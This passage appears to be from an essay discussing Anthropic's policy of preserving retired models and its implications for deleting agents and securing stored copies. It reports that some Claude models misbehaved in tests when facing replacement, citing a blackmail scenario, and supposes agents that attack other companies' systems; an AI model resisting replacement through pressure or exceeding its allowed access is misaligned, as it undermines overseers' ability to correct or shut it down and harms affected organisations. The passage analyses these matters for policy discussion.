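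Anthropic gave four possible downsides of retiring models as reasons for the policy. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, as in the blackmail scenario. Users who value a particular model lose access to it. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The last downside, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

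Only the last of these reasons depends on a model having interests, so someone who sees models only as property could still support the policy. It is less clear that preservation will make models accept shutdown more readily, because the leading models in the shutdown trials did not seem to be trying to avoid deletion.

The commitment would rarely prevent a fleet from deleting a misbehaving agent. Deleting an agent leaves the model's weights intact but removes that agent's own memory. If that memory matters morally or as evidence, the fleet can store an encrypted copy before deleting the agent, usually at little cost.

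But somebody could steal a stored copy and start it again. If the model has attacked other companies' systems, the company storing it would have to keep the archive offline and allow access only to several people acting together. Under a promise like Anthropic's, it would have to maintain those precautions for as long as it exists.
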